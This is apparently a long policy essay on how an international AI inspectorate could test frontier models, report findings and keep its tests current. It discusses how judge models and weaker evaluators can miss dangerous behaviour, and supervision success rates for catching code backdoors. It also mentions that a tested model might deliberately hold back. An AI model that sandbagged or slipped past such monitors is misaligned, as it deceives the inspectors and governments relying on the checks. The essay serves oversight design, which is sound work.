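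Missed problems and false alarms need separate tests. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested what an AI checker missed by planting 90 mistakes in papers, and tested for false alarms by having people examine 316 mistakes the checker had reported in other papers. An inspectorate could plant false accusations as well as false clearances. The inspected state would reasonably fear that a fabricated transcript might end up in the evidence against it, so the inspectorate should seal a list of the planted items in advance and remove those items before anyone drafts the finding.

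Quotas can limit how much reviewers take on each day, so that they have time to read properly, or require a minimum of unaided work to maintain their skills. Gan and Gan note that American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and that airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days.

Gan and Gan also model an organisation that chooses how much practice to pay for. With the less informative of two automated checkers, the organisation detected 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker worked and 75.0 per cent when it first failed. With the more informative checker, the organisation detected 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker worked, but it stopped routine practice and detected only 21.5 per cent when the checker failed. These numbers are illustrative, but they support having every inspector run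 some complete tests without agents each year. However, a quota measures only activity, so a reviewer can meet it by approving work without examining it.

Warning labels require fewer resources. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated cases with ChatGPT's help. Those who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. But three AI models produced the ratings, so an error that all three shared could be rated green.

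Inspectors should prioritize blind reading and use it for every transcript on which a finding depends. It is the only one of these remedies that gives the reviewer an independent assessment to compare with the machine's. Planting errors is the best way to check whether reviewers are reading carefully.

### What 300 clean transcripts can show

Suppose a test produces 10,000 transcripts, and a judge model flags 200 of them as possibly dangerous. Inspectors read all 200. They also read 300 chosen at random from the other 9,800 and find nothing the judge missed.

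The rule of thumb for repeated attempts, three divided by the number of clean results, also applies here. The inspectorate can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the 9,800 are dangerous transcripts that the judge missed, but that could still mean about 98 missed cases.

Whether a bound of 1 per cent is good enough depends on the rule the inspectorate is enforcing. If the agreement limits how often a model may behave in a certain way, the bound may be enough. If the agreement bans any model that can design a working weapon, one transcript of the model doing so is enough to show a breach, and the sample would probably not include it.

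| Dangerous transcripts among the 9,800 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 98 | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single case, inspectors would have to read 9,310 of the 9,800. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 39 working weeks.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every dangerous transcript they see. If they recognise only 80 per cent, the bound rises to about 1.25 per cent, or 122 cases. Readers may recognise even fewer if they know that the judge has already passed a transcript, so the inspectorate should mix flagged and unflagged transcripts and not tell readers which are which.

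A second judge model could re-mark all 9,800 unflagged transcripts. If it caught 90 per cent of what the first had missed, 98 missed cases would fall to about 10, but two judges with similar training may miss the same ones. Inspectors could also spend half their reading on the unflagged transcripts that the first judge ranked as most suspicious, which would improve their chance of finding a rare case if the ranking is better than chance. The other half, chosen at random, would then support only a looser bound of 2 per cent, or 196 missed cases. For a ban on a single dangerous act, the better chance of finding a case would be worth the looser bound.

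### Who answers for a mistake

An inspectorate could wrongly accuse a state or clear a dangerous model, and its testing agent could damage somebody's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists clear liability rules among the conditions for rigorous audits of AI companies. The paper is about private auditors, whereas an inspectorate created by treaty would come mainly under international law.

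The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out general rules in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. The articles are not a treaty, and lawyers dispute some of them. Under these rules, an organisation is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Its officials' actions in their official role count as its own conduct, even if they exceed their authority.

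No court seems to have decided how this applies to an AI agent. But the inspectorate's staff would have chosen the agent, set its limits and started it, so a tribunal would probably treat its actions as the inspectorate's. If a member state had lent the team that ran the agent, the answer would depend largely on whether the inspectorate or the state had effective control.

If an inspector follows the agreed procedure but reaches a wrong finding, it is not obvious that the inspectorate has broken any obligation. The agreement would have to create duties, such as disclosing contrary evidence and correcting errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving a company under audit a structured opportunity to correct factual mistakes, without letting the company influence the conclusions. The agreement could give an inspected state the same right.

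An inspector who is responsible for a decision may still be immune from being sued over it. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. UN officials are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. The secretary-general must waive an official's immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. An inspectorate outside the UN would need similar terms in its own agreement, since a hostile state could otherwise prosecute an inspector for spying or hacking.

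An international organization's legal immunity can leave outsiders it harms without compensation. The 1946 convention on UN immunities requires the UN to provide a way of settling private disputes. Yet after the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010, which investigators linked to a peacekeepers' camp, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts upheld its immunity. If a testing agent damaged a company's servers, the company could also be left without compensation.

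Older inspectorates offer only partial precedents. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement leaves most damage claims between the agency and a state to international law. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff leak confidential information, although a special commission can consider such disputes. States with frontier models to protect might not accept that exemption.

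| Who might answer | For a wrong finding | For damage by a testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Discipline for dishonesty or serious neglect | The same, with prosecution only if the inspectorate waives immunity |
| Inspectorate | Correction, and compensation if the agreement provides for it | First claim for compensation |
| Tool supplier | Breach of contract, for example if it hid a known fault | Breach of contract, and possibly claims by outsiders in national courts |
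| Inspected state | Its own breach, if it falsified or withheld evidence | A share, if it gave a false map of its network or ignored a leak |

The supplier would normally have no immunity, so injured outsiders might sue it instead of the inspectorate. Commercial suppliers would probably demand protection from such claims before taking part. The inspectorate could avoid that negotiation by using an open-weight model, but it might then have no supplier from which to recover its costs.

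The simplest arrangement for outsiders would be for the inspectorate to pay first and recover the money later from whoever was at fault. The inspectorate would need a fund for this, because under the 2011 articles states are not generally responsible for an organisation's wrongs just because they are members. The fund would do little for victims of false clearances, who might not know for years that an inspection had failed.

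Blaming the inspector who signed a finding would often be unfair, because a person can reasonably answer for a finding only if they have access to the evidence, enough time to read it and the power to refuse to sign.

### Isolated human assessors

An inspected state may want to deny a foreign inspector access to the evidence, because nobody can wipe a person's memory afterwards. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a way to give people access while limiting what they can pass on. Both sides would check and guard a data centre, preferably in a neutral country and if necessary with no outside connection. Automated tests would run there first. If these left a dispute unresolved, human assessors could enter and examine the parts of the model or data that the inspected state had agreed to show them.

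For each judgement, an assessor could send out one bit, meaning compliant or not compliant. Harack and colleagues suggest that even a flag visible from far outside the building might be enough to send it. Governments already examine source code from companies such as Microsoft and Huawei in tightly controlled rooms, though under much milder conditions.

The restrictions on assessors would depend on what they had seen. In the moderate version, they could not work for any state or major AI company for a set number of years afterwards. In the extreme version, they would live and work in isolated places for years, and the inspected state would verify their isolation. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version is unworkable in most situations, but would keep it for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. To make it more bearable, assessors could see the most sensitive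 material early in their term and do less sensitive work later.

Even the moderate version would keep 36 people under restriction at any time if the inspectorate used two assessors on each of six disputes a year and restricted each person for three years. Paying each of them a million dollars a year, which is within the range for senior AI engineers, would cost $36 million a year. They would also lose touch with a field that changes every few months.

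If an assessor who volunteered for isolation wants to leave after six months, keeping them there would amount to detention, and letting them go would break the promise to the inspected state. Money cannot solve this problem, so the parties would have to agree in advance that anyone may leave, and limit what each assessor sees accordingly.

Limiting the assessor's report to a single bit also makes it hard for the assessor to answer for the finding, because someone who can say only "not compliant" cannot explain the accusation. The inspected state could send its own cleared experts into the building to question the assessor, and a second assessor could examine the same evidence without knowing the first one's answer. Other member states would learn only whether the two assessors agreed.

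## Reporting results to member states

Once an inspector has signed a finding, the inspectorate has to decide how much of the evidence to send to the other member states. The agreement must also specify who judges whether a breach has occurred. The CTBTO and the IAEA handle these questions differently, and a draft AI treaty proposes a third approach.

### The CTBTO: data without a verdict

The CTBTO gives every member state the evidence and lets it reach its own conclusion. Under the treaty's protocol (Alva Myrdal Centre text), the data centre's bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements" about what an event was. Those judgements "remain the responsibility of States Parties". The treaty (CTBTO text) also entitles all member states to "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to the stored data.

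A state with its own seismologists can repeat the data centre's analysis, so it does not have to trust the centre. Other states can ask the centre for help. Under the protocol, a state can have the centre apply the state's own criteria for screening out natural events, or it can run its own software at the centre. It can also ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event. The result counts as the requesting state's product, not the CTBTO's, although all members may see it.

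The arrangement is fast. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, members receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected test within hours. It also gives governments less reason to pressure the staff, who accuse nobody. The drawback is that two governments can read the same bulletin and disagree, and a government without experts may simply follow an ally.

An AI inspectorate could not copy the CTBTO's open access to data, because the logs of a frontier model contain secrets and seismic recordings rarely do. It also should not copy the CTBTO's practice of sending out automatic event lists before people have reviewed them. A false report of an earthquake does little harm, but a false report that a country's model can design a pathogen could start a crisis. Until people have reviewed such a result, the inspectorate should seal the logs and warn only the inspected state,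 which may need to secure the model.

Custom screening would be easier to adopt. A member state that distrusted the inspectorate's grading could send its own judge model into the sealed room, run it on the logs and receive only a score. The inspected state would have to certify the judge model first. The agreement would also have to limit the number of requests, because a hostile state could learn secrets by collecting enough scores.

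### The IAEA: conclusions for a board

The IAEA's staff draw conclusions themselves. In 2024, they carried out more than 3,000 inspections and applied safeguards in 190 states (IAEA, 2025). Each year they report what they could conclude from this work. The most favourable result is the "broader conclusion", which means that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Shimizu (2026) noted in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that Japan had received it every year since 2004.

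The IAEA's staff report the facts, and its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 states, decides whether those facts amount to non-compliance. In a resolution on Iran, the Board (2026) described the agency's role as "objective technical reporting to the Board".

Most governments thus get a clear answer they could not have worked out alone, but they have to trust the people who wrote it. On Iran, that trust depends partly on which side a government is on. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work". At the same meeting, Iran's ambassador pointed members to a note setting out his government's reservations about the report (Najafi, *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, 2026).

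The IAEA reports urgent cases faster than its annual conclusions. Its Board discussed the annual report for 2025 in June 2026, up to 17 months after the events it covered. The Director General's report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), went to the Board and the UN Security Council on 4 June, and the Board was ready to adopt its resolution six days later.

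Inspectorates also face pressure over their conclusions because these can have serious consequences. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 constituted non-compliance, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. The timing does not prove that the finding led to the attacks, but anyone drafting a similar finding about an AI model would have to consider what governments might do with it.

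The Director General's report on Iran was marked "For official use only", yet Reuters had seen it within about a day, according to The Korea Times (2026). An AI inspectorate should therefore assume that anything it sends to dozens of governments will become public. The Director General also reported that the agency could not draw a conclusion about Iran for 2025. An AI inspectorate needs the same option, because otherwise it would have to report a blocked or inconclusive test as a pass or a fail.

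### Article XIII: a summary at the agency's discretion

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. Its website includes a draft treaty. Under Article XIII of the draft, a new agency, the ISIA, chooses the test methods, and its officials run the tests at its own sites or in data centres it monitors. Governments "may be informed" of which tests take place, and the agency "may provide a summary of the test results".

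Both clauses permit disclosure but don't require it, so a government that received nothing would have no grounds for complaint. The agency's Director-General may release details to governments or the public if this could be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

This reticence is partly because the tests are meant to show whether the treaty's thresholds need revising. The draft relies on other measures to catch cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a related proposal from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also proposes looking for breaches mainly by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. A summary might be enough for officials deciding whether to lower a threshold, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation because the accused state could not check it.

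Letting the Director-General decide which details to release would allow the agency to act quickly, without negotiating each release, and would protect secrets well. But the Director-General alone would bear the political pressure. Releasing details would in effect mean announcing a risk of extinction, and a Director-General who withheld them might later be accused of hiding it.

The If Anyone Builds It draft also limits what inspectors can report from challenge inspections. Under *Article X*, they pass to an Executive Council "only what information is pertinent to the treaty". In the MIRI proposal, the council's first members are the United States and China. If a council of two decided by majority, each country could block action on a finding about itself.

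For an agreement with many members, the IAEA's division of labour seems most suitable. The inspectorate would report whether a model had exceeded the agreed limit, and the member states would decide how to respond. Few governments could interpret raw logs, so sending them only data would leave the judgement to the handful with strong AI institutes. But the inspectorate should be required to supply evidence, as the CTBTO is, whereas the word "may" in Article XIII makes this optional.

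### What each level of access allows a report to claim

Inspectors should claim no more in a report than their access can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor can have high assurance that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Typical work | Example of a claim | What the auditor could still miss |
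|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, mostly putting questions to the system from outside | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Skills that need better elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and a partial view of how the model works | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Long-running concealment and hidden training |
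| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams that assume somebody is trying to deceive them | The company is within a computing limit, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion, and compromised chips |

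At AAL-1, auditors report only that they found nothing, how long they looked and what access they had. Brundage and colleagues think that an agreement between the United States and China may need AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade", but in January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. An inspectorate that started work soon would therefore have to limit its clearances to AAL-1 or AAL-2 claims, even if the agreement promised more. An accusation may need a lower level, because a test that finds a violation counts whatever access the auditors had.

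Better assurance also costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Testing 30 models a year at AAL-2 would cost at least $30 million.

Reports to member states should not generalise from one system to a whole company. A developer may have research models that it never releases, special versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about its best-known model can be true and still mislead anyone who assumes it applies to the others.

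### What a report should contain

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets reporting rules for on-site inspections, which are closer to AI testing than seismic monitoring is. The inspection report must describe the team's activities, its factual findings, the inspected state's cooperation and the access it gave, including any alternatives it offered. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The report goes to all member states, and an Executive Council considers whether a breach has occurred. Nobody has used these rules in a real case, because inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

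An AI report would need more detail:

- **Identity of the model:** its hash and version, which safeguards were on, and whether the state uses it in the same form.
- **Protocol:** the version, the budget for each attempt, the scoring rule and the agreed limit.
- **Access:** what the inspectors asked for, what they received, and the state's reasons for any refusal.
- **Elicitation effort:** the harnesses, attempts, computing and further training, and whether the score was still rising at the end.
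- **Results:** the scores with their uncertainty, and how often the testing agent misses behaviour that researchers have planted.
- **Deviations:** interruptions, dropped tasks, software changes and any failure of containment.
- **Human decisions:** who approved the removal of each safeguard, where people overruled an agent or judge model, and any dissent.
- **Gaps:** the skills, languages, tools and other models that the inspectors did not test.

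The parties would probably argue most about which gaps in testing to report. An inspected state would want few gaps listed, because each one weakens its clearance, while its rivals would want many. The agreement could prevent some of these disputes by fixing a list of skills in advance. The inspectorate would then mark each skill as tested, partly tested or not tested.

### How much detail to release

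A full report could show how to misuse the model, for example by printing the prompts that got past its safeguards. It could also reveal trade secrets, such as how the developer's harness works. Reporting only the verdict avoids most of these risks, but then nobody outside the inspectorate can check it.

The IAEA has faced complaints that it reports too little. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research organisation, objects that the agency's reports on Iran only list the declared sites "affected by the attacks", although information about the damage is public. The institute wants the IAEA's Board to order fuller reporting. An inspectorate would have trouble persuading governments to rely on its reports if they contained less information than the newspapers.

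**Tiered access** gives different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. In an international agreement, some of the readers would be the inspected state's rivals. The tiers might look like this:

| Readers | What they receive |
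|---|---|
| The public and all governments | The finding, the limit, the level of access, the uncertainty and the gaps |
| Technical delegates of the member states | The protocol, scores for each type of task, deviations and redacted transcripts |
| Cleared experts in the sealed room | The complete logs, including the prompts that got past the safeguards |

Since restricted reports leak, the material for technical delegates should contain nothing that would be dangerous if it became public. The cleared experts should come from several states, including some that neither build frontier models nor depend on the inspected state. They could then tell the other members whether the evidence supports the finding, without revealing the evidence.

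**Delayed release** works for information that becomes less sensitive with time. A prompt that defeats a safeguard is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness, and details of a developer's methods may lose most of their value within a few years. Instructions for making a pathogen do not become safer with age. A delay also does little to contain a weakness in an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model. The agreement should set the release date beforehand, or the inspected state will keep asking for more time. Even with a fixed date, the evidence would come too late for the decision at hand. It would mainly let outsiders check the inspectorate's past findings and see how often it had been wrong.

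**A right of reply** lets the inspected state correct errors and put its case. Under the test-ban treaty, the state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify information it thinks should not circulate. The treaty organisation's Director-General must adopt the state's proposed changes "wherever possible" and attach its comments to the report. In 2026, the IAEA circulated Iran's objections as a separate document. Attaching comments to the report is better because everyone who receives the report then also receives the state's response.

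Forty-eight hours would be too short for a report based on thousands of transcripts. Two weeks might be reasonable, if the state could not deploy the model more widely in the meantime. The duty to adopt changes "wherever possible" seems too generous for AI, because a state could use it to soften the conclusion. Letting the state correct facts and request the removal of secrets would be enough. The report should also give the number of passages removed and the reason for each, so that readers know where something is missing.

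An agreement could use all three. Tiered access matters most because it is the only one that lets people outside the inspectorate check the evidence before governments act on it.

### A specimen finding

Suppose an agreement bans models that can solve more than 50 per cent of a set of network-attack tasks, and the inspectorate has tested Heron-3, an invented model from the invented state of Arden. An overstated finding might read:

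> Heron-3, Arden's most powerful AI model, is safe. After six weeks of exhaustive testing, the inspectorate confirms that it cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Three AI judges agreed on 99 per cent of the results, so this finding is 99 per cent certain. Arden is complying with the agreement.

A finding that keeps to the same evidence might read:

> In this test, Heron-3 scored below the agreement's limit of 50 per cent for attacks on computer networks. It solved 80 of 200 tasks (40 per cent), with up to ten attempts at each. Allowing for chance, we are 95 per cent confident that its success rate under these conditions is below 46 per cent. A power failure interrupted 14 attempts, which we repeated. The model's hash matched Arden's declaration, but Arden refused us access to its training records, so we could not confirm how it made the model. We tested the model without its safeguards,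 and raised its score from 26 to 40 per cent with better tools and further training. The last two rounds of this work each added less than 2 points, but one inspector thought that we stopped too early. Her reasons are in Annex A. We did not test attacks on industrial equipment or tasks that need the internet. We cannot rule out that the model held back, or that Arden has other models. Arden's comments are in Annex B.

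The overstated version has errors in almost every sentence. Only Arden's own declaration supports the claim that Heron-3 is its most powerful model, and a test of one skill cannot show that a model is "safe". The model can carry out some attacks, since it solved 80 tasks. The judges' agreement does not measure their accuracy, and no test of Heron-3 can rule out undeclared models. The word "exhaustive" hides the refusal of access and the inspector's dissent.

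The careful version is several times as long, and many people will see only its first sentence, so that sentence has to name the skill and include the words "in this test". The inspectorate should be equally careful with accusations. If Heron-3 had solved 120 of the tasks, the inspectorate could have reported that the model exceeded the limit, but not that Arden had set out to build a cyberweapon.

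## Keeping the tests current as models improve

An inspectorate can fall behind the models it tests in three ways. Its tasks can become so easy that every strong model scores near the maximum. Its evaluator model can become weaker than the target models and miss what they can do. Approving new tools can take longer than producing the next generation of models.

If the tasks are too easy, inspectors can't tell from a high score how much more a model can do. Low scores are unreliable when the evaluator is weak, and the inspectorate could clear a dangerous model as a result. Slow approval of new tasks and evaluators makes both problems worse, because the inspectorate has to keep using the old ones.

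### Tests that models outgrew

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model scored 6.25 per cent, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* on the forecasting site Manifold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. OpenAI rounded this to 98 in *GPT-6 Astra* and called the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

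The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a corrected set followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If fatal errors were as common in Tier 4 as in FrontierMath overall, a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 67 per cent on the original version. An inspectorate could have mistaken a plateau at that level for the limit of the models' ability.

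METR ran out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Calculating it requires tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February it already considered the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

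METR published a new set of results on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

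The British institute has outgrown several simulated networks in a year. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) recalls. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

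The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A configuration error made the test easier than the institute had intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start. The next version will fix the error and test models from both outside and inside the network.

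The success rate on Zero Energy thus rose from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next. A test with a single final goal gives little warning of such a jump. For The Last Ones, the institute also counts how many of the 32 steps each model completes. An inspectorate would need partial scores like these to see that a model is approaching a limit.

Models still fail many of the challenges in some newer tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite. But the difficulty labels don't reliably predict how well a model will do. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with the labelled difficulty, from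 14 to 15 to 17 per cent. Astra's zero on the Elite challenges also doesn't guarantee that they will stay too hard for models, since Sol had scored zero on Zero Energy.

Replacing old material can make a test harder again. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website, Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 per cent when a cybersecurity benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model had probably learned about many of those vulnerabilities in training. The benefit is temporary, because the replacements also become public.

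A tester can also keep a test useful for longer by limiting the number of tokens the model can use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow cybersecurity suite so that it can compare models over time. Without that cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but an inspectorate could not clear a model on a capped score, because it may understate the risk. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

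### Evaluators weaker than their targets

If an agreement relied on open-weight evaluators, they would start months behind the best models. In the UK AI Security Institute's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. The gap in cybersecurity has since narrowed to between 4 and 6 months, according to a British official quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

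Experiments suggest that a weaker model can draw out some of a stronger model's ability, but not all of it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than the weaker model but below its own full ability. This shortfall matters to an inspectorate, which needs to know the most that a model can do. The experiments also didn't test a model that had a reason to hold back.

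How well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one seems to depend heavily on the task. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates success rates using games between models of different strengths. At a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, the stronger player would be expected to score about 91 per cent. For that gap, the paper estimates that supervision would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate but only 10 per cent of the time when the task is to catch a backdoor in code. These are extrapolations from games, so the contrast between the tasks is more useful than the exact figures.

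Even the newest models have trouble judging work with no clear right answer. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

An evaluator's weakness matters much less when software can check the outcome. The British institute did not build an intended route into Zero Energy, so it had no reference solution. It could still recognise success because the goal was to recover the password hash of a particular administrator account. A weak evaluator could confirm a stronger model's success in the same way, but it would find it harder to tell whether a failure was genuine or to suggest the approach that would have worked.

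The encouraging elicitation results described earlier, such as those from the sandbagging contest, mostly come from strong models testing weaker ones. An inspectorate could measure how quickly such results deteriorate by planting the same hidden behaviour in increasingly capable models. If an evaluator found the behaviour in 90 per cent of trials on weaker models but in only 50 per cent on models of its own strength, the inspectorate should expect a still lower rate on a newer, more capable model.

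### How far a year of approval sets the tests back

Suppose the parties finish a set of tests that suits today's models, and certification then takes 12 months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period:

2<sup>12 ÷ 4</sup> = 2<sup>3</sup> = 8

The parties would therefore approve the tests for models that can handle tasks eight times as long. If the hardest tasks now take an expert 16 hours, the models would by then manage tasks that take an expert 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be 2<sup>12 ÷ 7</sup>, or about 3.3, and the longest tasks would take an expert just over 50 hours.

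| Time since the parties finished the tests | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

The last row describes a suite that takes a year to certify and then stays in use for a year. The gap is eightfold on the day of approval and grows while the suite is in use.

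The gap would be larger for an open-weight evaluator model. If it is four to six months behind the frontier when certification begins, it will be 16 to 18 months behind when certification ends. At the faster rate, the best target models could then complete tasks 16 to 23 times as long as the evaluator can, and at the slower rate, five to six times as long.

Both doubling times are uncertain. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Leaving out any single model moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 5.3- to 7.6-fold growth in a year. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. All these figures depend on few models and even fewer long tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

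The seven-month figure is METR's older estimate, and it averages in several years of slower progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. In November 2025, AISI still estimated a doubling time of eight months. An inspectorate that based its timetable on any one of these estimates would probably have to revise it within a year.

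A task that takes people eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds a roughly similar amount of difficulty, so calculations based on task length are more meaningful for the long tasks that now matter.

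Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support his first claim. In October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although METR had measured much longer time horizons months earlier.

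The same figures give less support to Naam's argument about the rate of growth. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour ones. At that level of reliability, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases his argument on tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, where he finds much slower growth. The OpenAI figures are the company's own estimates, but they give an inspectorate little reason to plan for a doubling time much longer than seven months.

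The 12-month certification time is an assumption, because no inspectorate has yet certified such a tool. It could be too short, since nuclear-test monitors took 16 years to adopt NET-VISA.

### Five ways to keep up

Agents could write new tasks, but their record is mixed. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. However, the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found serious errors in problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. For now, agents look better suited to finding faults in tasks and producing variants than to deciding what to test.

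Much of the effort goes into human review, which took Epoch AI about a month after it announced the flagged errors. Agents may also write only tasks they can solve themselves, in which case the test could not measure abilities beyond their own. Tasks avoid this problem if they have a checkable goal but no solution built in by the author. But if nobody has solved such a task, a model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the task may be impossible.

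Modular certification would separate the parts of a tool that rarely change from those that change often. The parties could approve the isolation, network limits and logging once, then approve new tasks and prompts through a much shorter procedure. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about 30 per cent during a six-week procedure, compared with eightfold growth over a year.

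No international inspectorate has tried to keep AI tests current, but METR's January revision gives an idea of the work involved. METR changed its tasks and moved to the British institute's Inspect framework, then had to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. All the estimates changed somewhat. An inspectorate would have to rerun reference models whenever it replaced part of its test setup, so it would need to keep old models available.

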